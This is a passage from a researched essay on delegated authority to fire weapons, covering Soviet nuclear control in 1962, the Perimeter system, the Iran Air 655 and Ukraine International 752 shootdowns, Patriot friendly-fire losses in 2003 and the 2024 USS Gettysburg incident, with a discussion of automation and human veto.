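The Soviet Union faced the same choice during the Cuban missile crisis. Its commanders in Cuba apparently could not use the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow. But units with tactical weapons, meant to repel an invasion, could physically fire them, according to the National Security Archive.

Whether they had permission is less clear. General Anatoly Gribkov told a conference in Havana in 1992 that the high command had authorised them to fire if American airborne troops landed. He produced a draft order to that effect, but Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky had never signed it. Gribkov and other Soviet veterans then said that Malinovsky had given the authority orally before the commanders left for Cuba. The draft shows only that someone in Moscow considered predelegation, and the missing signature could just as well mean that Malinovsky decided against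 it.

The order that ended any such authority survives. On 27 October 1962 Malinovsky (1962) cabled General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, forbidding him to use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets or aircraft "without orders from Moscow". The cable begins "We categorically confirm", so it may have repeated an existing ban. Malinovsky also asked Pliyev to confirm receipt. The tactical weapons had no locks, so Moscow's control of them depended on Pliyev receiving the order and obeying it.

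### The submarine B-59

The cable's list does not include torpedoes. Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo aboard, and by 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting them. According to their logs, American destroyers tracked B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface, and it surfaced that evening. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December for the leadership in Moscow does not mention any incident aboard B-59. The story that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, nearly fired the nuclear torpedo comes entirely from later recollections, which the National Security Archive (2022) has collected.

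Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard. His account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), describes temperatures of about 50°C, too little drinking water and sailors fainting. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. When B-59 surfaced, aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired cannon past the hull. Arkhipov quotes the captain's instructions, which allowed him to use conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of "an armed attack". Arkhipov says the captain could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct after the first burst, and once under water nobody aboard would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them. But the searchlights had blinded the captain a moment before the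 firing, and he could not give orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov does not quote any rule for the nuclear torpedo or describe stopping anyone from using it.

*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on B-59. In it the captain, Savitsky, rages about sinking the Americans, then calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller and his equipment were blocking the stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling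 and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The two accounts disagree about when the outburst happened, and neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the conning tower. Savitsky probably came close to preparing the torpedo, since Arkhipov had little reason to raise the possibility if nothing had happened, but it is impossible to say how close. Moscow could not have intervened. If Ketov is right, the veto came from Arkhipov, who was standing nearby and could see what the captain had missed, and a blocked stairway gave him time to use it.

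### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Its Western nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that launches missiles by itself. The technical documents remain secret, and much of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, notably Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on nuclear command systems.

In these accounts, the leadership had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and other equipment would test whether the links to the high command still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. These officers could fire command rockets, which would broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving nuclear forces.

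On that description, Perimeter was a form of predelegation in which instruments checked some of the conditions for launch. People still made the final decision, but it is uncertain how much judgment they could exercise. Their orders may have required them to launch once the conditions were met, and officers sealed in a bunker would have had little information beyond the instruments' readings. Accounts also differ on how seriously Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational, but its current rules are not public. Other nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

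Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to make leaders less hasty, because a leader who is sure of retaliation even after death does not have to launch on the first uncertain warning. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Both could be right, because Perimeter, if Yarynich described it correctly, withheld that authority until there was evidence of explosions. Much would then depend on the reliability of the sensors, which outsiders cannot judge.

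### How far the comparison with autonomous weapons goes

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a president can reasonably expect to decide on each use personally. A force with thousands of attack drones may engage targets all day, and if one senior officer had to approve each attack, requests would arrive faster than the officer could judge them. An army can learn from its recent drone strikes, but nuclear use is so rare that no one has seen the instructions for it tested in a real attack.

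The comparison is closest in air defence. American presidents let commanders fire even nuclear weapons without prior approval when there was no time to ask and the targets were bombers in the air or submarines at sea. The same reasoning supports letting a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles. It gives little support for letting a drone attack vehicles in a town on its own, because civilians are present and a few minutes' delay often results in nothing worse than a missed target.

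A mistaken drone strike does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, so a commander might accept an error rate in drones that would be intolerable in nuclear missiles. But drones running the same software may all misread the same kind of object, and the mistakes could add up before anyone noticed a pattern. Separate human crews given the same vague order would probably not all misread it the same way.

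Engineers could build a drone that needs a fresh code for each target. That would be approval in the strict sense, and a drone that lost its link would hold fire. But an army whose enemy is jamming its radios would lose the main advantage of autonomy. A commander could instead enter one code before launch to arm the drone for a particular area and hour. This would keep a thief or a disobedient soldier from using it, as the early nuclear locks in Europe were meant to do, but the drone would still choose its targets after the commander entered the code.

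## Two airliners shot down: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. About three minutes earlier, a senior officer in Bahrain had agreed by radio that the ship could fire. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iran, the missile operator tried to contact a command centre, got no answer and fired anyway. Both crews apparently mistook an airliner for an attacker. Giving someone more senior the final say does not always prevent this mistake, since the officer in Bahrain approved the request from Vincennes.

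### How an Aegis captain sets the ship up to fire

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The captain decides how much of an engagement Aegis carries out by itself. In its manual and semi-automatic modes, Aegis tracks aircraft and helps the crew aim, but a person has to act before it fires a missile. In its most automatic mode, usually called auto-special, it fires at any tracked object that meets conditions the crew has set, unless someone stops it.

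The crew enter these conditions beforehand as "doctrines", rules for what the system should do with a track of a certain range, height, speed or identity. Many doctrines have nothing to do with firing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists several that were active on Vincennes, though censors removed other entries. One queried aircraft for identification codes every minute. Another would have labelled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. The crew had also set alerts for inbound aircraft at certain distances. The airliner flew through those distances during the engagement, but the alerts were not triggered, and the investigators did not explain why.

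A captain can also put a weapon in automatic mode and still keep it from firing. The only working close-in gun on the Vincennes was in automatic air-defence mode that morning, with "hold fire" switched on.

People, not Aegis, decided to fire at flight 655. Only the captain and the tactical action officer, who can direct the ship in combat on the captain's behalf, had authority to release weapons. The captain turned a firing key, and operators pressed buttons to choose the missile, assign a guidance radar and authorise the launch.

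### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 06:39 GMT Captain Will Rogers asked permission to attack them. The commander of Joint Task Force Middle East, aboard the command ship Coronado in Bahrain, asked Vincennes to check that the boats were not leaving. Permission came two minutes later. Vincennes opened fire at 06:43 and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

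Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, at 06:47, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with radio recordings and the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
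| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code | Report an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell the task force commander they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Continue warnings; Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Begin to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Inside 12 miles, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
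| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launch the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

The F-14 report probably came from another aircraft's identification code. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. The operator checking its identity had aimed the query equipment at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground may have answered, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying its signal to the ship. The operator saw a military code, Mode II, that was associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. Aegis never matched that code to the airliner. One officer jumped up and told Rogers the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

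The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The sailor who made them may have misread the display, or may have called out the falling range, which others then took for altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit it. The officer advising Rogers on air defence did not check the console directly in front of them before passing on the reports. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude.

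General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in an endorsement to the report that Rogers's use of "command by negation" inside the ship increased the captain's reliance on this adviser. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering.

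Automatic fire would not necessarily have been worse. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have attacked if the system's own data had been his only source of information. A doctrine that required a descent or a military code before firing would have spared the airliner, but the system would have shot it down under a doctrine that covered any unidentified aircraft within 10 miles.

### What the task force commander could check

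Under the rules of engagement, Rogers could act against an imminent threat without consulting anyone. At 06:51, Vincennes reported a closing F-14, said it intended to engage the aircraft at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether the commander agreed. The message was partly a report of intent, as under command by negation, and partly a request for approval. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

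There was time for a veto. Rogers turned the key about three minutes after that exchange, and the launch came 17 seconds later. Some of that delay came from an inexperienced officer repeatedly pressing "engage" without selecting a weapon. The radio link to Bahrain was working, and a short order to hold fire could have arrived before the launch.

The commander had very little information on which to base a veto. Coronado's receiver for the ships' shared radar data was out of order, so the commander relied mainly on voice reports. The US Department of Defense found that the commander could not independently verify what Vincennes reported. A working receiver would have shown the aircraft climbing, because Vincennes was transmitting the correct altitude even as the crew misreported it. But it might not have corrected the identification. Nobody had yet reported a descent when the commander agreed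 to the firing, so the decision rested on the claim that the aircraft was an F-14.

The American frigate Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, was also tracking the aircraft and could have offered a second opinion. Two of its sailors took the aircraft for a civilian flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would pass far from Sides, a reason that applied less to Vincennes. But Vincennes had just taken tactical control of Sides, and Rogers's air-defence adviser was responsible for relaying the frigate's air picture to Bahrain. Unless the commander there called Sides directly, any second opinion would have come through the officer who had just reported an F-14.

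Coronado's operations office also held an airline timetable showing that flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 on Sundays, including 3 July, but nobody had plotted the flight in the command room. The timetable could have given someone there reason to question the identification, but hardly enough to veto the shot with confidence, because the flight was nearly half an hour late and an operator on Vincennes had consulted the same information and still reported an F-14.

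The condition that Vincennes warn the aircraft first was also a weak safeguard. The ship had already been broadcasting warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. Commercial aircraft did not answer on the military frequency, and the airliner's pilots, busy with take-off and air traffic control, probably weren't listening to the civilian one. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. An airliner whose crew had not understood the warning would have kept approaching without replying, just as a fighter would if its pilot were ignoring it.

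Fogarty considered the commander's agreement correct, citing confidence in Rogers and Aegis as well as the information available. That may be a fair judgement of blame, but it also shows how little the second decision added. The false account then passed up the chain of command. The ship reported shooting down an F-14, and Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

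### The message from the launcher near Tehran

At about 02:00 local time on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces. It expected a counterattack and moved mobile air-defence launchers around Tehran, but left the airspace over the city open to airliners. One launcher, a Tor-M1 belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, stood west of the capital. The Tor-M1 is a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four.

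Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit flight 752. Its civil aviation authority later blamed human error, a misaligned system and a decision to fire without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). Much of the detailed chronology comes from Iran's final accident report of March 2021. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a Canadian government team tested that account against videos, expert advice and classified intelligence. The team had no access to the missile crew or the launcher's recorders, so it was easier to show that parts of Iran's account were implausible than to prove what had happened.

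Iran says the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 and left its north reference wrong by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report gave 107 degrees, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. An error like this rotates every bearing, so an aircraft to the south-east, at 135 degrees, would appear in the south-west, at 240 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's international airport but seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq, from which the crew might expect an American missile.

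The misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. But a Tor operator may see only an icon for an unidentified object, and the system cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile by itself. Some launchers can query aircraft electronically, though the Russian equipment may not work with civilian transponders. A camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not said whether this launcher had either device or whether anyone used them.

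Ukraine International 752 took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the operator detected it and began to classify it as a threat. Iran says the operator reported the target at 06:14:19, but the message never reached the coordination centre and does not appear in its recordings. The operator fired at 06:14:39, 20 seconds after trying to report and 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft.

Iran's stated rule required the operator to check the target with the centre and obtain approval, so the operator was not permitted to fire if the centre did not answer. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably given lower levels of command more authority to fire than usual during the alert, but considered it very unlikely that this operator was allowed to fire without approval. The team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator broke the rule, and could not confirm that anyone had sent the missing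 message.

The missile exploded near the aircraft at 06:14:56. Thirteen seconds later the operator fired a second. In its final report, Iran judged that the second missile probably had no effect on the aircraft, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. Canadian analysts concluded from video that it appeared to explode, but they could not determine what damage it caused. The airliner crashed at 06:18:23.

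The pause between the missiles made the second launch a separate decision. The operator had apparently watched the target survive and chosen to attack again, still without approval. Missile experts told the Canadians that the operator could probably have stopped either missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. With a working link, the centre would have had several more seconds to order this.

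### Where Canada found Iran's account incomplete

Iran's investigators treated the military's actions as outside their remit, except for a narrow account of one operator's mistakes. Global Affairs Canada objects that this account leaves out the people who trained and supervised the crew, and the other crew members inside the vehicle. The account also leaves unclear which headquarters the "coordination centre" was.

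The explanation for the misalignment is incomplete too. A crew would probably have driven the launcher such a short distance under its own power, which should not normally require realignment. Moving it by trailer with the power off could have caused the error, but the Canadians found no evidence of this. They also doubted Iran's claim that the launcher stayed on standby until 06:07, because an Iranian general had said units were at the highest level of alert, with "fingers … hovering over buttons to fire."

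If the launcher was operating, its commanders probably had earlier chances to find the fault. Four other airliners left the same airport between 04:54 and flight 752's departure, and each should have appeared on its radar in the wrong direction. The Canadian team reasoned that the operator would have asked the centre about them and that someone there should have noticed the fault. This is plausible, but the team inferred it from Iran's stated procedure, not from recorded conversations. If the radar was on standby, the earlier flights could not have revealed the fault.

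The cause of the communications failure is equally unclear. The general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, blamed either jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, caused by too little capacity or too much work for the people receiving reports. They asked why Iran had not reported the same trouble at other launchers and why there was no adequate backup.

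Most importantly, Iran has not shown whether anyone passed the information its armed forces already had about flight 752 to the launcher's crew or their immediate commanders. Air traffic controllers had asked for military clearance for the flight at 05:52, and the aircraft received it three minutes later. Iran says its military coordination office also had the flight's details and civilian radar data.

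Courts and investigators have disagreed about the operator's intent. In May 2021 an Ontario court found, in a civil case that Iran did not defend, that the missile attack was intentional and an act of terrorism. A month later the Canadian forensic team reported that it had found no evidence of premeditation and that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison for firing without authorisation and gave nine other defendants shorter terms. Misidentification remains the more likely explanation on the public evidence, though Iran's secrecy makes it hard to test.

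### The two chains of command compared

| Question | Iran Air 655 | Ukraine International 752 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the authority to fire? | Captain Rogers, in self-defence | The operator's superiors, by Iran's account |
| Within what limits? | Identify the aircraft positively unless it showed hostile intent or attacked; warn it first | Verify the target and obtain approval |
| What did the superior see? | Little beyond the ship's voice reports | A military office had flight data; what the launcher's commanders saw is unknown |
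| Could a veto arrive in time? | Yes, for about three minutes | Not through the failed link Iran describes |
| What did silence mean? | The captain could still fire in self-defence; in fact the superior answered | Hold fire, but the operator fired |

A stricter approval rule would probably not have saved flight 655, because the commander had already agreed that the ship could fire at 20 miles. Rogers was more cautious than that agreement required. He waited for more evidence and let the aircraft come much closer.

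Headquarters had also made the mistake more likely. The task force had instructed ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered that guidance corrected. Crowe thought the crew would probably have treated the airliner the same way even without the F-14 report, since it would still have been an unidentified aircraft presumed hostile.

Rogers's air-defence adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio to Bahrain, keeping the superior informed, and Fogarty found that doing both jobs reduced this officer's ability to assess the aircraft independently. He recommended giving the radio work to someone else when a ship divided its air and surface battles in this way. Freeing an officer to read the altitude display would probably have helped more than adding another approval from someone who couldn't see it.

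The case for central control is stronger in the shootdown near Tehran. The launcher would not have fired if the operator had obeyed the rule requiring approval. Iran could have enforced that rule with a coded lock like those on nuclear weapons, but the same communications failure would then have left the crew unable to shoot at a real cruise missile. Attackers often strike air-defence launchers first. Senior officials could have protected airliners without disarming the launcher by closing the airspace, but they chose to keep it open.

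If the operator had got through to the centre, the mistake might have been caught. An officer there with an accurate radar picture could have looked for the reported target to the south-west and found nothing. That would have given the centre a reason to hold fire even before anyone discovered the misalignment.

However, an officer who relied on the operator's report might have approved the shot. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had warned units several times that night about incoming cruise missiles. No American counterattack came, so the warnings were apparently false, but a target from the direction of Iraq would have fitted them. The Canadian team was confident that properly functioning command and control would have prevented the shootdown. That would have required the centre to check the operator's report against its own radar and flight data, and Iran has released nothing to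 show that the centre did this for any flight that morning.

The Vincennes case closely fits the objection that a superior will repeat a subordinate's error. But the commander in Bahrain could have asked whether the aircraft was climbing. At 06:51 the Vincennes crew's altitude reports were still correct, so the answer would have been yes. A climb did not rule out an attack, but it would have been a good reason to ask what the crew of Sides could see.

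## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot's software labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews of Vincennes and the launcher near Tehran, by contrast, had misjudged what their equipment showed or had set it up wrongly.

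### Software, crew and headquarters

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a truck, where an officer and an assistant watch radar screens. The software tracks and classifies each object, partly by its flight path and partly by whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query with a friendly aircraft's code. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force controller above it normally holds the authority to fire.

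According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the crew must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in automatic mode. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use this mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley mainly complains that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement under way.

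Headquarters can supervise a battery by approval (centralised control) or by veto (decentralised control), and this is separate from whether the battery is in automatic or semi-automatic mode. An "autonomous" crew, cut off from headquarters, may still decide every shot itself in semi-automatic mode, while a battery in constant contact with its battalion can be in automatic mode. If that battery is also under decentralised control, it will fire unless the battalion or the crew objects in time.

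Patriot units in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. These limits should have protected every friendly pilot, but they restricted fire by type of target, and software classified each target.

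### Three incidents in eleven days

| Aircraft | Mistake | Mode | Communications | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 23 March | Software labelled it an anti-radiation missile | Not stated by the British inquiry | Radio only, relayed through another battery | About a minute |
| US F-16, 24 March | Pilot took the Patriot for an Iraqi system | Automatic, by one unconfirmed account | Unclear | Unclear |
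| US F/A-18, 2 April | Software displayed a ballistic missile | Automatic | Battery and battalion in contact | Seconds |

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait before three in the morning and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, says the descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

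The British board called this battery "autonomous", but its crew could still talk to the battalion by radio through a nearby battery. They relied on this relay because their own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. They had no data link to show them the wider air picture. To veto the shot, the battalion would have had to hear about the track and reply through the relay within a minute.

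The F-16 incident took place the next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported US Central Command's statement that the pilot fired a radar-homing missile after the battery's radar locked on. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no Americans. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. This claim is weakly supported, since the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention it. If it is true, nobody was at the screens to stop a launch. Pilots had already tried to stop Patriots from targeting them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Lambeth on aircrews who made "frantic calls" to radar planes, asking them to get a Patriot to break its lock.

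After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to recheck a target. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed near Karbala on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system would fire unless the crew intervened, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

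According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said instead that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, that each report made the other units more confident, and that the centre ordered the launch. Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), a Texas television investigation based largely on unnamed sources, supports Hawley on the order to ready the launchers. Hawley is probably right about what the director meant, since a summary could easily describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. But Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the sequence of events hard to establish.

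The two accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Central Command said it had decided against any disciplinary action. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

Riggs's sources describe two occasions on which crews held fire. On the first, a battery about 100 miles further south had White's flight leader on its display as a missile. It had more time, and its officers examined the flight data instead of obeying orders to launch. The next day, the battery that had fired at White had lost contact with the battalion when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

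### What caused the shootdowns

Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the battery, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board gave a fuller explanation, listing eight contributory factors.

The software's classification criteria were one of them. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would not necessarily have removed the false track that led to White's death. Soldiers had seen such tracks before the invasion. Riggs was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into its operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers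 there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had similar trouble, and an internal Army report later found that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait.

The identification equipment failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a cause, though the codes would have been useless if the power failure had disabled Mode 1 too. IFF may have mattered less in White's case, because a query sent to a false track might get no reply even if a nearby aircraft's equipment is working.

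Isolation helps to explain the loss of the Tornado, since the board thought a fuller air picture would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found the same problem throughout the force. Patriot units, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, and a battery could be "very much alone". But the battery that shot down White was in contact with its battalion, and that contact spread the error. Two Patriot radars with the same software and open to the same interference can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

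The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises used generic threats and gave little practice at recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board thought the "largely automatic" procedure suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, the screens would have shown 41 false missiles and nine real ones, and a crew that believed every symbol would have been wrong about four times in five.

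### Why a supervisor loses the skill to intervene

Hawley argues that supervising an automatic system makes people worse at stopping it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." While the software works, the crew mostly watches status displays, and few people can stay alert for long when nothing happens. A long run of correct results also gives the crew less reason to check the next one. When something goes wrong, they must work out what is in the air and what the software is doing before they can judge whether to intervene.

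Over time, operators also get less practice at judging tracks themselves, much as pilots who rely on automatic controls lose flying skill. Yet operators need to know the system better to veto well than to run it routinely. Automation therefore increases the training a crew needs while removing experience that would have supplied some of it. Simulators help, but the rare, confusing cases are the hardest to reproduce. In Kuwait, Raytheon's trainer could not get Patriot to generate the false tracks for practice. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with "a warm body" at the controls.

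The 2003 shootdowns are better evidence that crews lacked the skill of questioning a track than that they had lost it. After 1991 the Army cut training, used less experienced crews and taught them by rote drill, so many had probably never learned the skill. They also had a minute or less to decide, which would have been difficult even for an expert. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations better than a war can. The crews who held fire had either more time or a recent reason for doubt, which suggests that people can still use a veto under those conditions. However, Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

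Hawley doesn't want the Army to give up automation. A crew that distrusted the software and checked every track would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. If officers had held fire on 15 real missiles, the result would have been disastrous.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is coming. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the rule was never really tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

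The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It also added oversight of decisions to engage, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Crews made the same kinds of mistake in later tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not go as scripted. This evidence is discouraging, but it comes from one expert and includes no error rates.

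Other remedies did not depend on the Patriot crew's judgement. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either the check or the warning could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before they flew back towards the battery.

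### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Friendly fire has continued to destroy American aircraft. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three F-15s in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports that another American aircraft caused the loss of an F-16 that December, and that an investigation is under way. The Navy has published a detailed investigation of an earlier case, in which the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024.

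Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. Its crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and launched a missile at each. The crew of one jet ejected before it was hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF and data link. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. Investigators still judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information available.

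The strike group could have countermanded Gettysburg's captain. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks at 23:25 GMT, and someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 23:26, so only an immediate order could have helped the two crews. The rest of the delay left a third F/A-18 at risk, which the ship had also targeted but did not fire on.

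U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, where sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis, after finding that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

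## Strike approval moved down the chain: the Islamic State campaign and Gaza

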